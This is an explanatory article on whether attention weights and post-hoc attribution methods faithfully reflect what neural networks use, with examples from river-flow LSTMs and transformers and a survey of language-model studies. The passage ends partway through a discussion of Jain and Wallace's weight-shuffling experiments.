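# Whether attention weights and post-hoc explanations show what deep learning models use

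## What the models compute and what makes an explanation faithful

Deep learning models are neural networks with many layers of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from reading those numbers why a network gave one output rather than another. Researchers therefore often present a prediction with an explanation, usually a set of scores that marks some inputs as more important than others. The scores have two main sources. Some networks compute *attention weights* as part of making each prediction. These are non-negative numbers that sum to one and set how much each position in the input contributes to a weighted average inside the model. For other networks, a separate procedure computes the scores after training, producing a *post-hoc explanation*. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly shows what the model's prediction depends on, and researchers have argued for years about how often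 common explanations are faithful. Models of rivers, soils and weather are useful for testing faithfulness because scientists already know a good deal about what drives the things these models predict.

Jiang, Bevacqua and Zscheischler (2022), in *River flooding mechanisms and their changes in Europe*, trained networks to predict daily river flow in 1,077 European catchments (a catchment is the land that drains to one point on a river). Each network received 180 days of precipitation, temperature and day length, and predicted the flow on the last day. For the highest flow of each year, they computed a heatmap of scores showing how much each variable on each day had raised or lowered the predicted peak. The scores came from integrated gradients, a post-hoc procedure that adds up the model's response as the inputs move from a reference value to their actual values. They grouped the scores for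 53,968 floods into three patterns and matched these with three causes of flooding: recent rain, earlier rain that had left the soil wet, and melting snow.

Suppose the heatmap for one flood is dark red on the three days before the peak. One reader might conclude that the network would have predicted less flow if less rain had been entered for those days. Another might conclude that rain on those days caused the flood. The second conclusion is about the river and does not follow from the first, which is about the network. The first could also be wrong, because the procedure that produces the scores makes its own assumptions.

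### An LSTM and its memory

The networks in that study were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory vector forward. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*, set out the equations for a rainfall-runoff model, that is, a model that predicts river flow from weather records. On day $t$ the network computes

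$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of inputs for the day, such as precipitation and temperature, and $h_{t-1}$ is the network's output vector from the day before. The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ hold the numbers that training adjusts, with a separate set for each of the first four lines. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\tanh$ maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The entries of the memory vector $c_t$, called memory cells, start at zero.

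The fifth line updates the memory cells. The forget gate $f_t$ sets what fraction of each cell's old content remains after each day, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new content in the candidate update $g_t$ enters the cell. The output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the memory passes into $h_t$, and after the last day a final layer turns $h_t$ into a single number, the predicted flow. If nothing new comes in, a forget-gate value of 0.9 leaves almost nothing of a cell's content after 100 days, while a value of 0.99 leaves about 37 percent, so the cell could keep information about the winter's snow until spring.

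Conventional river models have a similar structure, as Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) point out in *NeuralHydrology*. They keep stores of snow, soil water and groundwater, and update each from its previous level and the day's weather. But a hydrologist writes those update rules, whereas an LSTM learns whatever rules reduce its error in training.

None of the six equations contains an attention weight. The gates are not attention weights, although their values also lie between 0 and 1. Each memory cell has its own gate values on each day, and they do not sum to one across days. Explaining a plain LSTM therefore requires examining its internal states or applying a post-hoc method. The *NeuralHydrology* study compared memory cells with the stores of a conventional model and used integrated gradients to estimate how many past days influenced each prediction. In a snowy basin the estimate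 was at most 10 to 20 days in late summer and 140 to 150 days in the melt season.

### A transformer and its attention weights

A transformer has no memory that it updates day by day. Its layers mix information between all positions at once, whether the positions are words in a sentence or days in a weather record. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the design. Within a layer, each position supplies three vectors, all of them learned transformations of its current representation: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The position with query $q$ gives position $j$ the weight

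$$
a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_l \exp(q \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}
$$

and receives the weighted average $\sum_j a_j v_j$. The dot product $q \cdot k_j$ is large when the query and the key point the same way, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. With all queries, keys and values stacked as rows of the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula becomes

$$
\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V
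$$

Softmax, the operation in the fraction above, takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The scores are divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores would push softmax into a range where the gradients used for training almost vanish.

Each layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel. The original transformer used eight per layer, each with its own learned transformations, and combined their results with another matrix. A weighted average does not depend on the order of its inputs, so the model also adds a position signal to each input.

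A row of attention weights over past days already looks like a heatmap, and the model produces it with the prediction, without extra computation. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret, but researchers have disputed since 2019 whether the weights explain anything.

### Which architecture predicts the environment better

Environmental scientists use both designs. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *From RNNs to Transformers*, compared 11 attention models with an LSTM on daily river flow in 531 US catchments and 3,434 catchments worldwide, soil moisture at 1,317 sites, water held as snow at 525 sites in the western US, and dissolved oxygen, a measure of water quality, in 236 US catchments. (Weather models, which the benchmark left out, typically take the state of the atmosphere on a grid and predict the state some hours later.)

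Their main score was the Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE):

$$
\text{KGE} = 1 - \sqrt{(r-1)^2 + (s-1)^2 + (m-1)^2}
$$

where $r$ is the correlation between predicted and observed values, $s$ the ratio of their standard deviations and $m$ the ratio of their means. A perfect model scores 1. A model with a correlation of 0.9, swings 20 percent too small and a mean 10 percent too high scores about 0.755.

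| Task | LSTM | Attention model |
|---|---|---|
| River flow worldwide, from weather | 0.75 | 0.64 (Informer) |
| US river flow, from weather | 0.80 | 0.73 (Crossformer) |
| Water held as snow, from weather | 0.87 | 0.88 (Non-stationary Transformer) |
| US river flow 1 day ahead, from weather and recent flow | 0.89 | 0.81 (ETSformer) |
| US river flow in catchments absent from training | 0.62 | 0.63 (Crossformer) |
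| US river flow 7 days ahead, from past flow alone | 0.15 | 0.32 (Pyraformer) |

On the worldwide task, which Liu and colleagues class as regression because the model receives weather data but no past flow, the LSTM's median KGE was 0.11 higher than the best attention model's. The gap closed or reversed as the tasks became harder, though some of the reversals are slight, and a KGE of 0.32 still means a poor forecast. Tuning may also explain part of the LSTM's lead, since its settings came from earlier environmental studies, while the attention models were tuned only on the US river data. Still, an account of explanations in this field has to cover both kinds of model, because the best model for the standard river task has no attention weights, and the models that have them are strongest in unfamiliar catchments and at long range, where forecasters have the least other information.

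### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two properties that work on language models had often conflated. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing, and *faithful* to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its prediction.

They illustrate plausibility without faithfulness with an imagined system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, even though the highlights would have no connection with how the model worked. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts a similar result from 2018, when Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on handwritten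 digits with random labels. The network could do no better than guess, but many explanation methods still produced a sensible-looking outline of a zero.

An explanation can also be faithful but seem strange to an expert, and this case is easier to overlook. Jiang and colleagues gave their networks day length as an input because it improved accuracy in preliminary tests, mostly in northern Europe. Day length depends on date and latitude, so a network could use it to infer the time of year. A heatmap that attributed part of a flood peak to day length might then be entirely faithful, even though a hydrologist would find it strange. Kadem and Zheng (2026) make the general point in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that a model may solve its task by a method no person would think of, and that a faithful account of that method need not appeal to anyone.

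Jacovi and Goldberg reject human ratings as evidence of faithfulness because a person who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also reject comparing explanations with human notes on what ought to matter, because when the model is wrong, a faithful explanation must reflect the mistake.

The remaining test is to change something and see whether the prediction changes as the explanation implies. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) defend a modified form of attention weights and define faithfulness in this causal way. A feature of the input faithfully explains a prediction if the input has the feature and the model would have predicted something else without it. The definition is clear, but it does not handle redundancy well. Suppose two storms hit a catchment in one week and either alone would have led the model to predict a flood. If either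 storm is removed, the model still predicts a flood, so neither counts as an explanation, even though the forecast depends on the pair. Kadem and Zheng raise the same objection about components inside a network.

Tests of faithfulness treat such cases differently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight published measures and concludes that nobody has fully specified the relation that "faithfulness" refers to. One measure tests whether the scores of a group of inputs track the change in output when other values replace those inputs. Others test whether the inputs with high scores are enough to keep the output high. Such measures can rank two explanations in opposite orders even when neither explanation contains a mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg had already abandoned a yes-or-no verdict, calling strictly faithful explanation a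 "unicorn", and proposed degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. A claim that a heatmap is faithful therefore gives little information unless it includes the change used to test it.

### Attending, responding, encoding and using

Much of the confusion about explanations comes from answering a different question from the one asked. For example, a transformer might predict a river's flow in May from the previous year's weather, including the snow that fell in January.

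Attention weights can be read directly from the softmax output, and a head may place 0.4 of its weight on January. To measure how sensitive the output is to January snowfall, someone has to change the snowfall and run the model again, and the result can depend on the size of the change. If the predicted flow levels off once the snow passes a certain depth, then in a very snowy year a small change has no effect, while removing the snow altogether would eliminate the predicted spring flood.

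To find out what a network's internal state encodes, researchers train a *probe*, a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from the network's internal vectors. Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, used linear probes to look for soil moisture and snow in the memory of an LSTM that had received neither as an input. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by altering it while the model runs and checking how the prediction changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did this with language models, removing a property from the internal vectors and measuring the effect. The predictions did not necessarily rely on the properties that a probe could recover well. Under some conditions, probes even recovered meaningless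 noise better than chance.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such evidence by Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, on which each rung requires stronger evidence than the one below. A probe establishes an association, while an intervention shows that a certain change alters the output under the conditions tested. The top rung is for claims about what would have happened in one particular case, and they argue that these mostly go beyond the evidence that interpretability studies collect. A heatmap of a single flood is easily read as a claim of this kind. Testing such a claim is manageable for inputs, since anyone can rerun the network with different rain, although someone must still decide what rain to put in. It is harder for internal states, because nobody knows in advance which change to a memory vector amounts to less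 snow and nothing else.

### True of the model and true of the river

All four questions concern the network. *Physical realism* is a separate property, the agreement between how the model responds to its inputs and how the natural system responds. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, explain why faithfulness does not guarantee it. Here $f$ is the real relation between weather and river flow, $h$ is the network that approximates it, and $g$ is the explanation that a method computes from $h$. A test of accuracy compares the outputs of $h$ with observed flow, and a test of faithfulness compares $g$ with $h$. Neither test examines the mechanism behind $f$, which is how a catchment turns rain into flow. Oh and Jin therefore conclude that even a perfect score on both would leave open whether the network works as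 the catchment does.

Their conclusion is about mechanism, so it requires more than realistic responses. A network that matched the river's response to every possible change in the weather would be physically realistic, whatever it computed internally. But river records contain only the weather that happened, in which warmth, long days and melting snow coincide. A network can therefore predict the recorded flow well and still respond wrongly to added heat.

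Emma Ford, a hydrologist at the University of Oxford, describes estimating the size of winter floods in Britain in a post for the European Geosciences Union, *What machine learning can and cannot tell us about floods* (2026). The variables that ranked as most important changed when she added predictors, altered the spatial scale or switched to another method of interpretation. Latitude and longitude can rank high because they help a model capture regional patterns, although neither causes floods. Their high scores may be faithful to the model, and would mislead only someone who took them as evidence of causes.

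Attribution methods involve a related choice. According to *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), scores can reflect what the model computes or follow correlations in the data, and the better option depends on the application. Scores that follow the data can credit a variable the model ignores because it is correlated with one the model uses. Even these scores may not be physically realistic, since a correlation in the record need not reflect any process in the catchment.

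If a heatmap contradicts hydrology, either the method that produced it or the network may be at fault, and a test of faithfulness is needed to tell which. Agreement with hydrology may also be luck. Oh and Jin allow that a faithful explanation of an accurate model can suggest hypotheses about nature, provided that it has outside support from established theory, systems whose workings are already known, or experiments on the phenomenon itself. Jiang and colleagues had some support of this kind, since they found that floods from snowmelt had become less common in Europe over 70 years, as expected in a warming climate. That agreement supports the overall trend much more than it supports the heatmap of any one flood.

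## How attention weights enter a prediction

Anyone can read a transformer's attention weights directly, but the effect of a day's weight on the predicted river flow also depends on the value vectors, the other heads and all the later layers.

### Weights multiply values

Suppose a head reads only two days, and each day's value is a single number instead of a vector. The first day has a weight of 0.7 and a value of 0.1, so it contributes 0.07 to the output. The second has a weight of 0.3 and a value of 2, so it contributes 0.6. The second day supplies about 90 percent of the output despite its smaller weight, so a heatmap of the weights would rank the days in the wrong order.

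Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the output of a head as

$$
y = \sum_j a_j f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O
$$

where $x_j$ is the representation of position $j$, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value vector, and $W^O$ is the matrix that passes the head's result on to the rest of the network. They then measured the length of each term, $\lVert a_j f(x_j)\rVert$, instead of the weight $a_j$ alone.

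Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT, a transformer language model from Google, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier studies had found very large weights on the separator, a marker that BERT receives at the end of each stretch of text. They found that the separator's transformed vectors were short, and tended to be shortest where the weights were largest (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the products of weight and vector length were small. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, and in an average head the standard deviation of the vector lengths was 22 percent of their mean. So raw weights were badly misleading about separators and punctuation, but much less so about ordinary words.

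Softmax helps to explain why a head would put weight on nearly empty vectors. The weights have to sum to one even when no position holds anything useful. A head that responds to snowmelt, for instance, must still distribute its full weight over the year when it processes a dry September. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a study of language models, gives the relevant inequality:

$$
\Big\lVert \sum_j a_j v_j \Big\rVert \le \sum_j a_j \lVert v_j \rVert
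$$

If most of the weight falls on short vectors, the head's output must be short too. Transformer layers add their output to their input (a residual connection), so a short output leaves the representation almost unchanged.

The inequality gives only an upper limit, because long vectors can cancel each other out. Weights of 0.5 on values of 2 and −2 produce an output of zero. Direction therefore matters as well as length, and the measure in *Contribution Weights* (2026) includes both. In Meta's LLaMA language models, raw attention greatly overstated the importance of the first token (a token is a word or part of a word). Weighting by the length of the value vector reduced the overstatement, and including its direction reduced it further. Length and direction together accounted for about 73 percent of the variance in the first token's contribution.

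### Different weights, same output

If three days have values of 2, 2 and 0, weights of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) both give an output of 1.6. The first set suggests that the head relied mainly on the first day, and the second set suggests that it relied mainly on the second, but everything after the head receives the same number.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that attention weights can change without changing the head's output whenever the input is long enough compared with the value vectors. Consider a head that reads 365 days and has values with 64 entries. To leave the output the same, a change to the 365 weights must satisfy 64 equations, one for each entry, and one more equation keeps the sum of the weights at one. That leaves at least 365 − 64 − 1 = 300 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting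 the output. The weights must also stay non-negative, but softmax never produces an exact zero, so a small enough change is always possible. The largest possible change can be very small when one day has nearly all the weight.

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and called the remainder *effective attention*. In the three-day example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, (0.4, 0.4, 0), which again gives 1.6. These numbers sum to 0.8, and in other cases some can be negative, so they can't be read as shares. Naim and Asher object to this, and their modified weights come from a different projection that keeps a proper distribution. In BERT, effective attention and raw attention are identical for passages shorter than 64 tokens and diverge as passages get longer. Effective attention also lacks raw attention's peak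 on separators in the middle layers, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' findings from measuring vector lengths.

A day with an effective attention of zero can still influence the output. If the third day is deleted from the example, softmax divides its 0.2 between the other two days in proportion to their weights, which rise from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.75 and 0.25, and the output rises from 1.6 to 2. The third day added nothing to the sum, but it took weight away from days that did. Measures of vector length miss this effect too.

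The proof shows only that nobody could work out the weights from the head's output, but a person explaining a prediction can read the weights directly. It does not show that the head could have produced the alternative weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts an alternative only if the head's own query and key computation can generate it.

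Counting dimensions suggests that this restriction matters a great deal. With the keys fixed, the head can change its weights only through the query. If the query also has 64 entries, the weights it can reach form a set of at most 64 dimensions, while the set of all possible weightings of 365 days has 364. The alternatives with the same output fill 300 of those dimensions. In a 364-dimensional space, sets of 64 and 300 dimensions typically meet only at isolated points, so the head usually cannot reach nearby weights that give the same output. Retraining the query and key transformations could make other weightings reachable, but the result would be a different model.

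### Positions that already contain other positions

An attention weight applies to the network's internal vector at one position, though heatmaps usually label it with the input at that position, such as a word or a day. The vector may already hold information from other positions. In a model with an attention layer on top of an LSTM, for example, the LSTM's output for 30 April depends on its memory, which may include information about snow that fell in January. A large weight on 30 April could then pass on the effect of January's snow, and the heatmap would show nothing in January.

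Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, studied LSTMs with attention on language tasks such as classifying reviews and answering questions. They measured how similar an LSTM's output vectors $h_1, \dots, h_m$ are to one another with a quantity called conicity, the average cosine between each vector and the mean vector:

$$
\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos(h_i, \bar h), \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j
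$$

If all the vectors were identical, conicity would be 1 and every set of weights would produce the same average. The vectors in the trained LSTMs had a conicity between 0.43 and 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions. For several datasets, randomly shuffling the attention weights hardly changed the output. Similarity between the vectors may not fully explain this result, because even a cosine of 0.77 corresponds to an angle of about 40 degrees, which is far from identical.

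Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, supply another part of the explanation. Their classifiers apply a linear final layer to the weighted average, so the prediction score equals

$$
\sum_t a_t\,(w \cdot h_t + b)
$$

where $w$ and $b$ belong to the final layer. The term in brackets is the score the model would give if all the weight were on position $t$. In an ordinary LSTM trained on film reviews, most positions taken alone gave nearly the same probability as the full model, including the positions of neutral words. The vectors could differ in many ways that the final layer disregards, and redistributing the weights would still change little.

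Both groups changed the training to make the weights matter more. Mohankumar and colleagues penalised conicity. On Yelp reviews, this reduced the share of attention on punctuation from 28.6 to 3.1 percent, while accuracy fell only from 95.6 to 95.4 percent. Tutek and Šnajder penalised the distance between each LSTM output and the input word at the same position. Shuffling the weights then lowered F1, a measure of classification accuracy, by 18 points on film reviews, compared with 5 points for the ordinary model. Their method generally had less effect as they stacked more LSTM layers, though the pattern was uneven.

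These remedies produce new models whose weights are easier to interpret, but they do not explain an already trained model. They may also work less well for river models than for models trained on reviews, because a penalty that ties each day's vector to that day's weather works against the long memory a river model needs to predict snowmelt.

Transformers mix positions too, because each layer averages over the previous layer's outputs. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each internal vector in BERT. The token at the same position had a median share of 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the twelfth and last. The passages averaged 58 tokens, so an equal split would have given each token less than 2 percent. Vectors in the last layer therefore still reflect the token at their own position,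 and a linear map could recover 93 percent of the original tokens from them. But most of what an attention weight passes on in a late layer comes from other positions.

### Following the weights back to the input

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back through the layers. Both start by averaging the weights of all heads in layer $l$ into one matrix $W^{(l)}$, whose rows sum to one. To allow for the residual connection, which carries each position's own vector forward, they mix this matrix equally with the identity matrix $I$:

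$$
A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}W^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I
$$

*Attention rollout* multiplies these matrices from the last layer down to the first:

$$
R = A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}
$$

Each entry of $R$ sums the strengths of all paths from one input to one final position, where a path's strength is the product of the weights along it. *Attention flow* treats the weights as pipe capacities and finds the maximum flow between an input and a final position. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and paths that share a pipe must share its capacity.

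The two methods can disagree even in a tiny network. Take two layers with the same weights and two positions, January and April. April gives 0.8 of its weight to January and 0.2 to itself, while January gives 0.6 to April and 0.4 to itself. After the adjustment for the residual connection, April's row becomes 0.4 for January and 0.6 for April, and January's becomes 0.7 for January and 0.3 for April. For the final April position, rollout gives

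$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{January:}\quad & 0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.52\\
\text{April:}\quad & 0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.48
\end{aligned}
$$

Flow takes the smaller number on each path instead of the product:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{January:}\quad & \min(0.6, 0.4) + \min(0.4, 0.7) = 0.8\\
\text{April:}\quad & \min(0.6, 0.6) + \min(0.4, 0.3) = 0.9
\end{aligned}
$$

Rollout ranks January first, while flow ranks April first. The flow values do not sum to one because the method computes each separately.

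Both methods assume that attention and the residual connection contribute equally in every layer, but the real proportions depend on the lengths of the vectors. When a head places its weight on vectors of almost zero length, the representation passes through almost unchanged, yet rollout still redistributes half the credit according to those weights. The methods also leave out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, which transform each position between attention layers. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge that they make many simplifying assumptions. They also warn that, without a correction, both methods favour the start of the sequence in models where each position can read only earlier ones, as in many forecasting models.

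Attention rollout's calculation includes nothing after the last attention layer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout does not depend on which class an image model scores highest. In a model that predicts river flow, rollout could not distinguish a day that raised the prediction from one that lowered it, because its scores are never negative.

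Abnar and Zuidema found that, in a six-layer grammar model, attention rollout and attention flow agreed with other importance scores better than raw final-layer weights did. The improvement almost vanished in a larger model that classified film reviews. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, calls rollout empirically motivated but not theoretically justified. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies it to transformers that predict a single number, and treats the result as a description of how attention connects the inputs, not of how the internal vectors change.

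### Attention, gradients and removal in a one-layer model

In a small enough transformer, it is possible to write down exactly how attention relates to other explanations. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, did this for a model with one attention layer followed by a linear layer, which classifies texts as positive or negative. With a single head, the model's score is $f = w \cdot \sum_t a_t v_t$, where $w$ holds the weights of the linear layer. A fixed query $q$ determines the attention weights. The gradient of the score with respect to the input vector $e_t$, which gives the effect of a very small change to token $t$, is

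$$
\nabla_{e_t} f = a_t\left[\,W_v^\top w + \frac{w\cdot(v_t - \bar v)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,W_k^\top q\right], \qquad \bar v = \sum_s a_s v_s
$$

where $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing the token's value. The second arises because a change to the token also changes its key, and so draws weight towards it or away from it. Drawing weight towards a token raises the score only if its value does more for the score than the average value $\bar v$.

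The attention weight multiplies the whole expression, so in this model a slight change to a token with almost no weight has almost no effect. A token with a large weight can also have little effect, because the bracket can be small, and the bracket can be positive or negative. Raw attention is therefore better evidence that a token did not matter than that it did, at least for small changes. In deeper models, even low attention is not good evidence that a token did not matter, because the token can reach the output through other positions.

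Lopardo and colleagues also analysed LIME, a method that deletes random sets of words, records the model's outputs and fits a linear model to them. For long texts with one head, they showed that LIME's score for the word at position $t$ is approximately

$$
\tfrac{3}{2}\, w\cdot\left(a_t v_t - a'_t v'_t\right)
$$

where $v'_t$ is the value of the blank token that replaces a deleted word, and $a'_t$ is the weight of a blank at that position in a text made entirely of blanks. If the blank's value were zero, the score would be proportional to weight times value as the final layer reads it, much like the products 0.07 and 0.6 in the first example. A word to which the final layer assigns no score contributes nothing through its attention weight, however large that weight is.

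In one review that Lopardo and colleagues examined, the average and the maximum attention over the heads both ranked "popular" as the most important word, but neither LIME nor any of the gradient methods did. They conclude that gradients and LIME offer more insight than attention weights. The formulas partly support this, since gradients and LIME both take the final layer into account and attention weights do not. But the gradient and LIME formulas differ from each other, and LIME's score depends on the choice of blank. The model also has no residual connections or feed-forward networks, so the exact results do not carry over directly to larger transformers.

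### Combining attention with other signals

Many recent methods multiply attention weights by gradients, so that the explanation depends on the output as well as on the weights. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, build on one such method, Grad-SAM, which computes

$$
M = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(l,h)} \odot \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^{(l,h)}}\right)
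$$

Here $A^{(l,h)}$ is the matrix of attention weights for head $h$ in layer $l$, with $H$ heads in each of $L$ layers. An entry of $M$ is large when a weight is large and raising it would raise the output. The method discards negative gradients, so it cannot identify inputs that lowered a prediction. In a river flow forecast, for example, it could miss the effect of a hot, dry week.

Eggen and colleagues turn $M$ into scores for individual words with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. The version that did best overall uses only the row of $M$ for a summary token, which BERT uses for classification. They tested it by masking the highest-scoring words and measuring how far the model's output fell. On IMDb film reviews, the output fell by 0.236 on average, compared with 0.133 for the same scores without gradients and 0.178 for SHAP, a widely used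 method that estimates Shapley values by masking inputs. On news articles, SHAP did better, with an average fall of 0.163 against 0.144. The attention-based version needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas SHAP needs many forward passes.

The improvement over attention alone comes from the gradients, not the Shapley calculation. In the best version, the value of a group of words is the sum of their entries in $M$, and Eggen and colleagues note that the Shapley values then only rescale those entries. The approach assumes that attention carries most of the information that determines the output, and they suggest that this assumption probably explains why their scores differ from Shapley values computed on the model itself.

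Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, modify rollout for image models. They treat each head separately, multiply its weights through the layers, and keep only scores well above that head's average. A second version first multiplies the weights by gradients for the chosen class. On photographs of Mexican buildings, they deleted image regions in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the model's score (lower is better). The gradient version scored 0.282 and ordinary rollout 0.345, although the standard deviations across images were around 0.15 or more.

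This test does not address a weakness in the construction, which multiplies head 3 in one layer by head 3 in the next as if they formed a single channel. A transformer combines the outputs of all heads after each layer, and the numbering of heads is arbitrary. Ayyar and colleagues also compared their maps with records of where people looked in the photographs, which measures whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful.

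AttnLRP works backwards from the output, dividing the score among the inputs to each operation, including softmax and the products of queries, keys and values. It keeps the total constant from layer to layer. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe such a conservation rule as one of several choices, such as the reference input, on which an attribution depends.

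Most of these methods also assume that the network runs once. *GRAF-VLA* (2026) extends gradient-weighted attention to robot-control models that run their attention layers repeatedly to produce one action. A weather model that feeds each forecast back in as the next input poses a similar problem, because the attention weights at later steps apply to the model's own earlier predictions rather than to observed weather.

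## Experiments on attention weights in language models

Large attention weights can fall on vectors that hardly affect the output, and different weights can produce the same output. How much this matters varies between trained models, and researchers have measured it mainly in language models. Jain and Wallace (2019) started the dispute in *Attention is not Explanation* by testing whether the words with the largest weights also matter most by other measures, and whether different weights lead to a different prediction. They expected both to be true of faithful weights.

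Jain and Wallace's main model had an attention layer on top of a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text forwards and backwards so that each word's output vector can reflect the words on both sides. They trained such models to classify film reviews, news stories, tweets and hospital records, to answer questions about short texts, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

### Comparing attention with gradients and word removal

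For each text, Jain and Wallace computed the gradient of the output with respect to each word, dropped its sign, and compared the resulting ranking of words with the ranking by attention weight. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which, leaving ties aside, is

$$
\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}
$$

where $C$ is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. They also removed each word in turn, ran the model again and ranked the words by the change in output, a procedure called leave-one-out. For comparison, they trained models with a simpler "averaging" encoder, which transforms each word separately and passes no information between words. The table gives some of the mean correlations with attention, as a range where the two classes differed.

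| Task | LSTM, gradients | LSTM, word removal | Averaging encoder, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.31 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38 to 0.47 | 0.38 to 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN news stories | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions that need two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

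A correlation of 0.37 means that attention and gradients rank just over two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. At 0.65, the share is more than four fifths. Across all the tasks, the mean correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the LSTM and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the averaging encoder. Jain and Wallace therefore suspected that the mismatch arose because the LSTM mixes information between words.

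Long texts contain many irrelevant words, and their arbitrary order could pull any rank correlation towards zero. Jain and Wallace accept this, but point out that it would also lower the correlation between gradients and word removal, which was generally much higher than the correlation of either with attention. They could not rule out that attention gives the same top few words as the other measures and differs only lower in the ranking.

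Jain and Wallace also held the attention weights fixed when they calculated the gradients, which excluded any effect a word has by changing the weights. Measuring a word's importance by removing it includes that effect, and the correlations with attention were about as low, so the exclusion probably explains little of the low correlation between gradients and attention.

### Shuffling and replacing the weights

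To test the second property, Jain and Wallace kept the LSTM's vectors the same and changed only the weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in output. In many texts, shuffling made little difference even though a single word had a large weight. For one negative film review, the heatmap highlighted "waste" and the model's output was 0.01, near the negative end of its scale. Weights that highlighted "was" instead gave the same output, and the median change from shuffling was 0.006.

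They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while moving the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the distance between two sets of weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$
\text{JSD}(\alpha,\beta) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \alpha_t \ln\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \beta_t \ln\frac{\beta_t}{m_t}, \qquad m_t = \frac{\alpha_t + \beta_t}{2}
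$$

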